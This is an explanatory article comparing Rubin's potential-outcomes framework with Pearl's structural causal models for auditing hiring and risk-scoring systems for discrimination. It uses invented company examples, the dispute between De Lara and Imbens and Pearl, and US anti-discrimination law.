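# Rubin's potential outcomes and Pearl's structural causal models in auditing decision systems for discrimination

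## The two frameworks and the terms an auditor needs

Potential outcomes and structural causal models are the two main mathematical languages for cause and effect. The first came out of statistics and the analysis of field experiments, and its main figures are Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. The second combines path diagrams from genetics with equation systems from econometrics, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it its present form. Auditors use both to ask whether a decision system, such as a program that ranks job applicants or a risk score that a judge consults, treats people differently because of a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts differential treatment.

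Suppose a company screens job applications with a language model. Two thousand men and two thousand women apply. The screener shortlists 600 of the men (30 per cent) and 400 of the women (20 per cent), and a rejected woman complains. Many different processes could have produced this ten-point gap in the records. The table below splits the same totals by experience for two invented versions of the company.

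| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, five years' experience or more | 525 of 1,500 (35%) | 175 of 500 (35%) |
| Version 1, less than five years | 75 of 500 (15%) | 225 of 1,500 (15%) |
| Version 2, five years' experience or more | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Version 2, less than five years | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Total in either version | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) |

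In version 1, men and women with similar experience do equally well, and the whole gap arises because three-quarters of the men but only a quarter of the women have five years of experience. In version 2, the two groups have the same mix of experience, but women do ten points worse in each band. An auditor who saw only the bottom row could not tell the versions apart.

Equal rates do not rule out discrimination either. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, generated about 61,000 synthetic résumés from US population statistics and had language models, some of which also read images, score them for five occupations. They examined 120 combinations of occupation, résumé format, protected attribute and model. In six, the attribute affected scores only through education and experience. In another six, a direct effect of the attribute and an opposite effect through the contents of the résumé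 added up to nearly zero, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have passed the system. "Nearly zero" means that a 95 per cent confidence interval included zero, so some of these cancellations may only reflect imprecise estimates. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, make the same point with an invented start-up. Half of its new hires are women, who perform better than the men, but a direct pay penalty cancels the extra pay their performance should have earned them.

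### Potential outcomes

The potential-outcome framework begins with units and a treatment. A unit is whatever the treatment acts on, here a single application. The treatment is the variable whose effect the auditor studies. In an audit it may be the protected attribute itself, someone's perception of it, or the decision. For now, the treatment A is the first name at the top of the application, with A = 1 for a woman's name and A = 0 for a man's. The outcome Y is 1 if the screener shortlists the application and 0 if not.

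Every application then has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result it would get under a woman's name, and Y(0) is the result it would get under a man's. The effect of the name on an application is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the woman's name keeps the applicant off the shortlist, 0 if the name makes no difference, and +1 if the woman's name gets the applicant onto it. The company's files hold only one of the two values because each application went in under one name. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2026) therefore describes the framework as turning causal inference into a missing-data problem.

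Holland described two ways around this problem. The first relies on stability. People who flick a light switch believe they have seen both of the lamp's potential outcomes because they assume that the lamp responds the same way from one minute to the next and that the first flick doesn't affect the second. Software can come close to meeting these assumptions. If a screener returns the same score for the same text and keeps no memory of earlier submissions, an auditor can submit one application under two names and see both results. Auditors cannot rerun archived decisions or applicants' careers in this way.

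The other way is to give up on single units and estimate an average effect, such as E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the mean over all applications. This average is an estimand, the exact quantity the auditor sets out to measure and defines before using any data. Because the complaint concerns women, the auditor might prefer the average effect among applications that did carry a woman's name, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1], which can differ from the average over all applications.

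The raw gap in shortlisting rates is a different quantity again. Holland called it the prima facie causal effect, and a line of algebra splits it in two:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + { E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0] }

The first term on the right is the effect of the name among the women's applications. The term in braces compares how the women's and the men's applications would have fared if they had all carried men's names. If the two piles differ only in name and experience, then in version 1 the first term is zero and the term in braces is minus ten points. In version 2 the two values are swapped.

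To get from records to an effect, the auditor needs four assumptions, and each can fail in hiring.

No interference means that the name on one application does not change the result of another. This holds if the screener shortlists every application above a fixed score, but not if it takes the best 1,000, because moving one applicant onto the shortlist then pushes another off.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment the unit received: Y = Y(1) if A = 1, and Y = Y(0) if A = 0. This assumes that the treatment has only one version, but if the treatment is "a woman's name", there are thousands of versions. A name also suggests age and ethnicity, so two auditors who pick different lists of names may be measuring different treatments. The usual textbook example of this problem, which Wang and colleagues repeat, is the "effect of obesity" on heart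 disease. Rubin combined the assumptions of no interference and a single treatment version into one, the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA).

Overlap, or positivity, requires that every combination of covariates (the other recorded features of a unit) occur with each value of the treatment. For example, applications that list a women's college almost never carry a man's name, so the records contain few or no comparable applications from men.

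Ignorability, the demanding assumption, requires the treatment to be unrelated to the potential outcomes among applications with the same recorded covariates L. Assigning names at random ensures this, but an auditor who works from files has to argue for it, and the argument fails if the screener reads something that the auditor did not record. For example, this could happen with career breaks that applicants explain in a cover letter, which are more common among women and may lower the score whatever the name.

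Where all four hold, the average effect follows from quantities in the files:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = Σ over l of { E[Y | A = 1, L = l] − E[Y | A = 0, L = l] } × P(L = l)

To apply the formula, the auditor compares women's and men's names within each profile, then averages the differences, weighting each profile by its share of the whole pool. In each version, half of the 4,000 applications show at least five years' experience. The formula gives ½ × (35 − 35) + ½ × (15 − 15) = 0 for version 1 and ½ × (30 − 40) + ½ × (10 − 20) = −10 points for version 2.

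### Structural causal models

Pearl's framework begins one step earlier, with an account of how each variable comes about. A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one for each variable, with unobserved background terms that stand for everything the model leaves out. For the company, with S for the applicant's sex and Q for experience, it might look like this:

```
S = f_S(U_S)            sex
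Q = f_Q(S, U_Q)         experience
A = f_A(S, U_A)         name on the application
Y = f_Y(Q, A, U_Y)      shortlisted or not
```

The functions can take any form, and the auditor need not know them. The equals sign means "is determined by", so experience helps determine the shortlist but not the reverse. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left, which here gives S → Q, S → A, Q → Y and A → Y.

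Pearl (1995) stressed in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* that a graph's missing arrows express its assumptions. This graph has no arrow from S to Y, which means assuming that the screener can detect an applicant's sex only through the name or the years of experience. A line in an application about captaining a women's rugby team would refute that assumption. Pearl also assumed that the background terms are independent of one another, so the auditor has to add any outside factor that influences two variables to the graph as an unobserved variable.

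A do-intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and lets the change pass through the other equations. Under do(A = 1), the third line becomes A = 1, the last becomes Y = f_Y(Q, 1, U_Y), and the rest stay the same. That last expression is the potential outcome Y(1), so the equations yield the potential outcomes that Rubin's framework starts from. Under do(S = woman), the change also passes through the equations for experience and name. Do-interventions depend on what Wang and colleagues call autonomy, which means that replacing one equation leaves the others intact. If the vendor retrains the screener on the auditor's doctored applications, f_Y changes and the prediction no longer applies.

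Pearl sorts questions about such a model into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. The following questions apply each level to the screener.

- What share of applications with women's names did the screener shortlist? This is P(Y = 1 | A = 1), and the files answer it.
- What share would it shortlist if every application carried a woman's name? This is P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)).
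- Given that the screener rejected this woman's application, would it have shortlisted the same application under a man's name?

The first two questions can have different answers. In version 1, the files show 20 per cent for women's names and 30 per cent for men's, but the adjustment formula gives 25 per cent for both if only the names are changed across the whole pool.

Each level requires information that the one below it cannot supply. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) holds that statistical data alone cannot answer questions about interventions, and that controlled experiments cannot answer retrospective questions about what would have happened otherwise. Wang and colleagues borrow an example that shows the difference between interventional and retrospective questions. Somebody offers you $10,000 for correctly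 calling a coin flip, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads instead of tails makes no difference on average, but because this flip landed tails, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose an experiment confirms that the experienced applicants in version 2 are shortlisted at a rate of 40 per cent under men's names and 30 per cent under women's. Changing a man's name to a woman's might take a place from 10 in every 100 applicants and give one to nobody, or it might take a place from 40 and give one to 30 others. Both possibilities are consistent with the two averages, because an experiment in which the screener sees each application only once cannot show how the two potential outcomes pair up.

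### Confounders, mediators, colliders and the parts of a gap

A confounder is a common cause of treatment and outcome. When the treatment is the name, the applicant's sex is a confounder because it largely determines the name and also influences, through the applicant's career, the experience that the screener scores. The graph shows this as the path A ← S → Q → Y. Pearl calls it a back-door path because it begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment. A set of variables meets his back-door criterion, and is therefore sufficient to adjust for, if it contains nothing the treatment affects and blocks every back-door path. Experience meets the criterion here. Sex does too in principle, but adjusting for it would leave almost no overlap, since hardly any women apply under men's names.

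A mediator is a variable that the treatment affects and that in turn affects the outcome. If the auditor asks about the effect of sex instead of the effect of the name, experience becomes a mediator, even though the data haven't changed. Adjusting for it then removes part of the effect under study. Whether to adjust for experience therefore depends on which treatment the auditor has chosen, and that choice can't be settled by a statistical test on the data.

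A collider is a variable with two causes. Conditioning on it, for instance by looking only at cases where it takes a certain value, makes those causes associated. Suppose that men and women submit portfolios of equal quality, and that the screener shortlists men who score above 60 and women who score above 70. Shortlisting is then a collider, because it depends on both sex and quality. The two are unrelated in the full pool, but the shortlisted women have better portfolios on average than the shortlisted men. An auditor who receives only the shortlisted files will find a link between sex and quality that the screener created, and may well take the women's stronger files as a sign that the system treats women well.

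An auditor can use these terms to divide a gap into parts. The total effect of sex is the change in the outcome when sex changes and everything downstream responds, including careers. The direct effect is the change when sex changes and the mediators stay fixed. The indirect effect is the change that passes through the mediators. *Fair Enough?* (2023) illustrates the direct effect with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where it is any change in the decision when an applicant's gender changes but the department stays fixed.

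Whether an effect counts as direct always depends on which mediators the auditor lists. If the company's auditor lists only experience, a penalty that the screener attaches to women's names counts as direct. Yu and colleagues include names and addresses among their mediators, so they would count the same penalty as indirect. Two audits of the same system can therefore report different direct effects without either being wrong.

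The spurious effect is the part of a group difference that comes from common causes rather than from the protected attribute. Suppose the men in the pool are older, because the trade took in few women twenty years ago, and older applicants have more experience. Some of the gap then reflects an age difference that sex did not cause. *Fair Enough?* notes that spurious effects lie before the attribute in the causal order. Because sex is settled at conception, a common cause in the strict sense is hard to find, and the association usually arises from who ends up in the applicant pool. People may reasonably disagree about whether the old recruiting pattern should count as an effect of sex, and therefore about where to draw the arrows in the causal graph.

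It also affects what the data can show. A quantity is identifiable if the stated assumptions and an unlimited sample of the available kind of data would be enough to compute it. Pearl explains that one can prove a quantity is not identifiable by finding two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate exactly the same data but imply different values for it. Version 1 of the company provides such a pair. In one model, women have less experience because employers and families interrupt their careers, and the total effect of being a woman is minus ten points, all of it indirect. In the other, age accounts for the whole difference in experience, and the total effect is zero. Both models reproduce the table exactly, so adding rows would not decide between them, but adding a column for age might. The effect of the name is zero in both models, so the same files can be enough to determine that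 effect but not the total effect of being a woman.

### An experiment one could imagine, a mechanism one can draw

The notation for potential outcomes goes back to an essay on crop trials that Neyman wrote in Polish in 1923, later translated into English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman imagined an urn for each crop variety, containing one ball per plot of land, with each ball labeled with the yield that the variety would give on that plot. Drawing a ball from one urn removes the balls for the same plot from all the others, since a plot can carry only one variety. Neyman also ran into the obstacle that still blocks questions of the third level. His formula for the margin of error contained the correlation between two varieties' yields on the same plot, which cannot be observed in any trial, and he advised setting it to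 1, at the risk of overstating the error. Imbens (2020), *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, cites the same missing correlation to explain why researchers in this tradition are wary of firm answers about what would have happened. The data can only narrow most such answers to a range.

Rubin extended the idea beyond randomized trials. In his 1972 research report, *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Experimental and Observational Studies*, he advised randomizing whenever possible but called the careful use of nonrandomized data "reasonable and necessary" in many cases. Rubin (1974), *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, made the approach known. In 1986 Holland named it "Rubin's model" and wrote that a cause must be something to which each unit could have been exposed or not exposed. By this rule, schooling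 can be a cause but a student's race or gender cannot. This is why the discussion above starts with the name on an application, which an auditor can change, rather than the applicant's sex.

The other line of work began with the geneticist Sewall Wright's path diagrams in 1921 and continued through the econometric equation systems of the 1940s. By 1960 economists had described an intervention as wiping out an equation, and in 1986 the epidemiologist James Robins published the general adjustment formula. Pearl's 1995 paper combined graphs, equations of arbitrary form and interventions in one system. He used the notation set(x), which he later changed to do(x), and showed that the back-door criterion could replace ignorability judgements about unseen potential outcomes.

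Researchers who follow Rubin start by describing the experiment that would answer their question if it could be run, including who would assign which treatment to whom. Those who follow Pearl start by drawing a graph of how the decision is made. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, observe that Rubin's approach may need fewer assumptions, since it concerns only the treatment and its outcomes and not every relation in the system, and that it is the natural choice for randomized trials. A graph requires more assumptions but is useful when the causal structure is complicated. The choice is partly a matter of habit, because potential outcomes can be derived from an SCM, though Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, point out that an SCM cannot be recovered from potential outcomes alone.

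Pearl and Dana Mackenzie opened *The Book of Why* (2018) with a list of causal questions, including whether hiring records can prove an employer guilty of a policy of sex discrimination. Imbens, an economist who uses the potential-outcomes approach, thought the book's answer indirect because it requires someone to first supply the full graph of how the world works. He added that it is easy to argue for an arrow in the graph but hard to convince a seminar that an arrow is absent. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the potential-outcomes approach. An auditor who declares the name on an application ignorable, given ten recorded covariates, is also making a claim about how the world works, but without a graph that the employer's lawyers could inspect arrow by arrow.

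## Where the two frameworks give the same answer and where they differ

The two frameworks are equivalent only with qualifications, and in hiring these are enough for the choice of framework to reverse an audit's verdict. Pearl has long held that choosing between the frameworks is choosing a language. In his textbook *Causality* (2009), he wrote that "a theorem in one is a theorem in the other". K. A. Markus, in a 2021 article in *Economics and Philosophy*, accepted only a weak equivalence, arguing that such comparisons leave out whatever in Rubin's theory does not translate easily into structural models.

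### Translating one framework into the other

Translating a structural causal model into Rubin's framework is easy, since the model's equations yield potential outcomes. In *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, Ibeling and Icard (2023) worked out what the reverse translation requires. They treat a Rubin model as a table in which each row is a unit with a probability and each column is a potential outcome. The researcher decides which columns to include. For example, a researcher might include a column for the result under a woman's name but none for the experience an applicant would have had as a man. A structural model has no such gaps, because its equations give every variable a value under every intervention. Ibeling and Icard call a Rubin model "full" if it also has every possible column.

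A structural model represents a Rubin model when it gives the same joint probabilities for all the potential outcomes in the Rubin model's table. This is provably possible exactly when the Rubin model extends to a full one in which every unit satisfies two conditions, composition and reversibility.

Composition means that forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Reversibility concerns two variables that might influence each other. Suppose that setting a screener's score to "high" would make the recruiter say yes, and setting the recruiter's verdict to "yes" would make the score high. Reversibility then requires that the recruiter say yes when neither is set. The table below gives three invented job applications to a company whose software revises its score after the recruiter responds.

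| Application | Score | Verdict | Verdict if the score is set to high | Score if the verdict is set to yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | yes | yes | high |
| 2 | high | yes | no | high |
| 3 | low | no | yes | high |

Application 1 satisfies both conditions. Application 2 violates composition because its score is already high, yet setting the score to high changes the decision from yes to no. Application 3 violates reversibility. Setting its score to high would produce a yes, and setting its decision to yes would produce a high score, but without intervention it has a low score and a no. Equations with this kind of feedback have two solutions, and Ibeling and Icard allow only structural models whose equations have a single solution for each unit under each intervention. Models without feedback loops always meet that requirement.

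When no other variable is held fixed, composition is the consistency assumption that every potential-outcomes study already makes. Ibeling and Icard also proved that every Rubin model, including those that break the two conditions, is a coarsened version of one that a structural model can represent. A model may therefore break the conditions because its variables lump different things together. Suppose a screener shortlists an application under the name Catherine, then rejects it when the auditor resubmits it under the name Kayleigh. If the audit file records both names as "woman's name", the application breaks composition, as application 2 does. Recording the actual names removes the violation.

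The requirement that the table extend to a full one matters separately. Suppose an employer asks recruiters, at random, to hide the names on some applications, and the recruiters do so exactly when asked. Now imagine an application with three entries in its row:

- shortlisted if the name is hidden, with nothing stated about the request;
- rejected if the name is hidden and the employer asked for this;
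- rejected if the name is hidden and the employer did not ask.

The entries are consistent until someone adds a column for whether the employer would have asked. Neither answer then fits, because both imply a rejection and the first entry has the application shortlisted. Ibeling and Icard built a family of examples containing such units. Across these examples, the true average effect ranges from 0.5 to 0.75, but everything an experiment could measure stays the same, so the standard estimator for trials with imperfect compliance always gives 0.5. In a classic 1996 derivation of that estimator, Joshua Angrist, Imbens and Rubin excluded these cases through what they presented as a choice of notation. The exclusion follows from composition and their assumption that the request affects the result only through the hiding of the name. Researchers in Rubin's tradition thus sometimes seem to rely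 on composition, which is built into Pearl's models.

### Two analysts and one set of applications

None of this guarantees that two auditors who use the same records will calculate the same quantity. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, gives a hiring example in which they do not. T is gender, with 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, X is work experience, and Y is the score an application receives:

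```
T = U_T
X = αT + U_X
Y = X + βT + U_Y
```

The number α is the extra experience that men have because of their gender, for instance because employers gave them more chances earlier. The number β is the amount the scoring adds directly for men. De Lara reads U_X as an applicant's merit or effort. U_Y covers everything else that affects the score, and it is independent of gender and experience. Both analysts want to know how much the scores of applicants with experience x would have changed, on average, if their gender had been different.

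The structural analyst intervenes on T and recalculates the other variables from their equations. Under do(T = t), experience becomes αt + U_X, and the score becomes αt + U_X + βt + U_Y, which is (α + β)t + U_X + U_Y. Changing t from 0 to 1 while holding the background terms U_X and U_Y fixed raises every applicant's score by α + β, which is the effect the analyst reports.

The potential-outcomes analyst posits Y(0) and Y(1) and assumes consistency, overlap, and ignorability given X. These assumptions permit a comparison of men and women who have the same experience:

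E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] = E[Y | X = x, T = 1] − E[Y | X = x, T = 0]

The first term on the right is x + β + E[U_Y] and the second is x + E[U_Y], so this analyst reports β.

A woman with U_X = 5 and U_Y = 0 has five years of experience and a score of 5. The analysts differ because each in effect compares her with a different man.

| | α = 2, β = 1 | α = 2, β = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | 5 years, score 5 | 5 years, score 5 |
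| A man with the same U_X | 7 years, score 8 | 7 years, score 6 |
| A man with the same experience | 5 years, score 6 | 5 years, score 4 |
| Structural analyst reports α + β | +3 | +1 |
| Potential-outcomes analyst reports β | +1 | −1 |

When β = 1, the analysts agree that the process favors men but disagree about how much. When β = −1, the structural analyst tells the employer that being a man adds a point, while the other analyst says it subtracts one. More data would not resolve the disagreement, since neither has made a statistical error.

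De Lara connects each answer to a view of fairness. Scoring with β = −α passes the structural analyst's test because it makes up for the experience that women were denied. Scoring with β = 0 passes the other test because it treats equally experienced men and women alike. The appeal of the first view depends heavily on reading U_X as merit, but in real files U_X is whatever else determines experience, including age and luck.

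### Why the example does not refute the equivalence

The two analysts mean different counterfactuals by "had the applicant's gender been different". The structural analyst keeps the background terms fixed and lets the applicant's experience change with gender, while the potential-outcomes analyst keeps experience fixed. De Lara calls the first counterfactual *mutatis mutandis* (after changing what must change) and the second *ceteris paribus* (other things being equal).

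The second analyst's assumption also cannot hold for the first analyst's counterfactuals. With α = 2, a woman with five years of experience has U_X = 5, and a man with five years has U_X = 3. If both had been women, the structural model would give them average scores two points apart. Gender is therefore related to the structural counterfactuals even among people with equal experience, which ignorability given X rules out.

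The potential-outcomes analyst's model has a structural counterpart, as the equivalence implies. De Lara's proof constructs one in which gender and experience share background causes but gender does not cause experience. In that model, intervening on gender changes the score by β and leaves experience unchanged. The model fits the same records, but in the example it is wrong about how men came to have more experience. The theorem guarantees that some structural model matches a given set of potential outcomes, but that model need not be the true one. According to De Lara, Pearl chooses to define the potential outcome Y(t) as the outcome under do(T = t), and Rubin's framework does not require this definition.

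A follower of Rubin might object that the second analyst should not have adjusted for experience, which comes after the treatment, gender. Imbens notes that researchers in this tradition adjust for variables that take their values before the treatment, and that adjusting for later ones is rarely helpful. Without the adjustment, the analyst would compare the average scores of all men and all women and, provided gender is unrelated to U_X, get α + β. De Lara replies that the mathematics allows the second analyst's procedure and that published studies of sex and race have used it. Adjusting only for pre-treatment variables is a good rule, but an auditor can't assume that a study that "controlled for qualifications" followed it.

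An analyst using a structural model can also compute the other number by setting both gender and experience and comparing the scores under (T = 1, X = x) and (T = 0, X = x). The difference is β, the direct effect. De Lara therefore argues that the conflict is between two definitions of a counterfactual, not two kinds of model, and asks authors to state which definition they use. He criticizes a fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan for presenting both frameworks in the same notation, even though the answer in this field depends on the distinction.

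### When the answers coincide

De Lara's general result shows when an auditor can ignore the difference between the two frameworks. The outcome equation is Y = f(T, X, U_Y), where X is experience. Under ignorability given X, the potential outcome Y(t) has the same distribution as f(t, X, U_Y), with experience at its actual value. Under a do-intervention, the outcome is f(t, X_t, U_Y), where X_t is the experience the person would have had with T = t. The two expressions are identical if T does not cause X. If T does cause X, they generally differ, except in special cases such as an outcome that does not depend on X. The result assumes that overlap holds, that the outcome causes neither T nor X, and that no hidden common cause affects both the outcome and either T or X.

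Most medical studies meet the condition that the treatment does not change the variables the analyst adjusts for. A patient's age and weight at enrollment may influence which drug the doctor prescribes, but the drug cannot change those earlier values. The name on a job application also meets the condition, because changing it does not alter the years of experience listed. An analyst who intervenes on the name and one who assumes ignorability given experience would therefore agree about both versions of the invented company.

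Race and sex usually don't meet the condition that the attribute must not cause the covariates. They are settled at or near the start of life, and almost everything in a personnel or court file comes later, including schooling, occupation, address, arrests and years in work. If a society's treatment of women or a racial minority affects these covariates, the attribute is one of their causes. De Lara cites the Berkeley admissions, where an applicant's sex influenced the choice of department.

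If the treatment affects even one covariate, the two frameworks can give different answers, as De Lara shows with smoking. A gene makes people more likely to smoke, smoking raises blood pressure, and all three affect health. An analyst who assumes ignorability given both the gene and blood pressure recovers only the direct effect of smoking, while the effect of intervening on smoking also includes the harm done through blood pressure. A typical audit file also mixes covariates that the protected attribute cannot affect, such as year of birth, with ones it may affect, such as years of experience.

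Even when the condition holds, the two frameworks agree only on the distribution of each potential outcome separately, and therefore on averages. They can still differ on how each person's two outcomes are paired. De Lara constructs a case in which every assumption holds and the average effect is one point in both models. The effect is one point for everyone in the structural model but varies from person to person in the Rubin model.

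### Imbens and Pearl on what an analyst can defend

Either framework can express most causal questions, so much of the remaining dispute is practical. In a 2019 draft, Imbens listed five reasons economists prefer potential outcomes. Pearl (2020) answered them one by one in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*.

Imbens and Pearl disagree first about which assumptions each framework makes easy to state. Imbens's leading example is monotonicity, the assumption that a treatment or an incentive never has the opposite of its expected effect on anyone. A potential-outcomes analyst can write it in one line, and Imbens finds that graphs do not naturally represent it. Pearl replied that his framework uses the same line, because structural models contain potential outcomes and a graph only summarizes such a model. Ibeling and Icard's analysis partly supports both. A structural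 model can satisfy monotonicity, but no graph with an arrow from the incentive to the treatment implies it. An auditor who presents only a graph has therefore not stated the assumption.

The two frameworks differ more sharply over ignorability. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie called judging it directly "a cognitive nightmare". In hiring, for example, the auditor would have to consider applications with the same recorded covariates and judge whether women's names are as common among those that would succeed under a man's name as among those that would fail. Few people have intuitions about that. With a graph, the auditor can ask whether anything missing from the file affects both the name and the shortlisting. Imbens replied that economists have reasoned directly about potential outcomes since the 1950s, when they began to model people as choosing an occupation by comparing what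 they would earn in each. He added that ignorability is so familiar that researchers probably understand what a study assumes from the name alone. That may be true of economists, but the readers of an audit include judges and personnel managers, who may not know the term.

Imbens illustrated his doubts about absent arrows with an example Pearl often uses. In the example, attitudes to social norms affect smoking and seat-belt use, and attitudes to health and safety affect seat-belt use and lung cancer. Imbens found it very implausible that the graph had no arrow from health attitudes to smoking, and once he added one, the data no longer identified the effect of smoking on lung cancer. The number of these decisions grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and for each pair somebody must draw an arrow or justify leaving it out.

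The benefit of that work, as Wang and colleagues point out, is that a structural model with independent background terms identifies every interventional effect in the system, whereas ignorability typically identifies only one. An auditor with a single question may not need the other effects.

Imbens argues that "she did not get the position because she is a woman" has no clear meaning until someone names an intervention, such as hiding the candidate's sex from the people who decide. Pearl considers this an unnecessary restriction on ordinary scientific speech. He wrote that economists of the 1940s would have put down an equation for earthquake damage without debating whether anyone could assign earthquakes. Imbens's requirement is useful to an auditor because naming an intervention also identifies what the employer should change, but the disadvantages a woman faced earlier in her career are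 still real.

Pearl conceded the most about how graphs had been used in practice. Imbens had complained that books on graphs rely on toy models and sometimes look like "a set of solutions in search of problems". Pearl saw "much truth" in this but blamed economists for rejecting graphs outright, and pointed to epidemiology, where researchers now use them routinely. He compared economists who run experiments without graphs to a fleet exploring the Atlantic in leaky boats with no compass. Neither man offered a test in which teams using each framework analyzed the same problem, so the exchange can't settle which approach leads to fewer mistakes.

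Gorbach and colleagues took a more useful route, constructing three problems that are easier with potential outcomes and three that are easier with graphs. In the first group, the covariates are related in ways that an ordinary causal graph handles badly:

- associations with no direction, such as those between the sizes of neighboring trees;
- feedback loops;
- variables that are exact functions of others, as when a total score is the sum of its parts.

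An analyst who accepts ignorability can adjust for such covariates without describing how they relate to one another. A graph user can often avoid describing those relationships too, by merging the covariates into one node, so the advantage is mostly convenience. Exact functions cause more trouble when an analyst uses software to learn the graph from data, because they can make two variables with shared causes statistically independent.

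In the second group of problems, an analyst who adjusts for covariates by habit gets the wrong answer. In one, structured like the seat-belt example, adjusting for a covariate that precedes the treatment gives an estimate of 0.06 when the average effect is 0.16. Gorbach and colleagues deliberately chose extreme numbers, and they cite simulations in which this bias is usually small. In another, the analyst can't get the right answer by adjusting for any set of covariates, but can with a formula derived from the graph. To use it, the analyst must fix one covariate, called a trapdoor variable, at some value, and in an unlimited sample any value gives the same result. A Finnish study of the effect of education on income used primary-school grades as the trapdoor variable. The last problem has so many interlocking variables that Gorbach and colleagues used software to simplify the formula. An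 analyst could derive it with potential outcomes alone, but would have to list every independence assumption by hand and start again after any change.

### Graphs that contain potential outcomes

In 2013, Thomas Richardson and James Robins proposed combining the two frameworks in a single-world intervention graph (SWIG), a causal graph redrawn for one particular intervention, with the potential outcomes as nodes. *A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks* (2022) describes how the analyst splits each variable in the intervention into a random part, which keeps the incoming arrows, and a fixed part, which takes the outgoing ones. The analyst then relabels every variable downstream of the fixed part as a potential outcome.

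Take the invented company's graph again, with sex S, experience Q, name A and shortlisting Y. Setting the name to a woman's gives this SWIG:

```
S → Q → Y(1)
S → A
1 → Y(1)
```

The random part, A, is the name the applicant used, and the fixed part, 1, is the name the auditor imposes. Experience blocks the back-door path, as it did in the original graph, so A is independent of Y(1) given Q. This is the ignorability assumption, which the auditor has read off the graph.

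*Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) restates Pearl's do-calculus in terms of potential outcomes. The do-calculus is a set of rules for turning questions about interventions into questions about data. The restated rules are simpler, and they yield equalities that the do notation cannot express.

SWIGs require weaker assumptions than a structural model with independent background terms. In De Lara's example, such a model implies that the experience a person would have had as a woman is unrelated to the score the same person would have received as a man with, say, five years' experience. No experiment could check this, because nobody can be observed in both cases. A SWIG contains the potential outcomes of one intervention at a time, hence "single-world", so it requires no assumption about how outcomes from different interventions are related.

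The construction also shows why De Lara's two analysts disagree. When gender is split, its fixed part has arrows to both experience and the score, so experience appears in the graph as X(1), the experience the applicant would have had as a man. The second analyst's ignorability assumption conditions on the recorded experience X, which is not in the graph.

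## Turning a complaint of discrimination into a causal question

De Lara's two analysts disagreed because nobody had told them which comparison to make. In a real audit, that choice depends largely on the law under which the applicant complains. American and European law each recognize two main forms of discrimination, which raise different causal questions.

### What the law means by "because of"

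In the United States, disparate treatment is intentional discrimination on the basis of a protected attribute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, forbids employers from rejecting someone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Courts usually read "because of" as a but-for test, under which the attribute is a cause if the decision would have been different without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, and added that a decision can have several but-for causes.

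*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) includes a case against the tutoring company iTutor among 15 US enforcement actions over algorithms. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, alleged that iTutor's software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Under such a rule, a rejected woman of 57 would have passed if she had been 54 or if she had been a man, so her age and her sex are both but-for causes of the rejection.

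A woman's name is a but-for cause of her rejection if she is rejected with it, Y(1) = 0, but would have been shortlisted with a man's name, Y(0) = 1. Since 1991, Title VII has also let plaintiffs win, with more limited remedies, by proving that the attribute was a "motivating factor", but the Supreme Court requires but-for causation for disparate treatment claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Suppose a screener subtracts five points for a woman's name and shortlists everyone above 60. A woman who scores 40 would have scored 45 with a man's name and still been rejected. Her name affected her score but not the decision, so an auditor has to know whether the claim concerns the score or the decision.

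Disparate impact does not require intent. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) in *Mobley v. Workday*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed what a plaintiff must prove: a significant disparity, a specific employment practice, and a causal relationship between the two. The cause here is the practice, not anyone's race or sex. An employer can defend the practice as a business necessity, but as Chien and colleagues explain, the defense fails if plaintiffs can identify a less discriminatory alternative that achieves similar business objectives.

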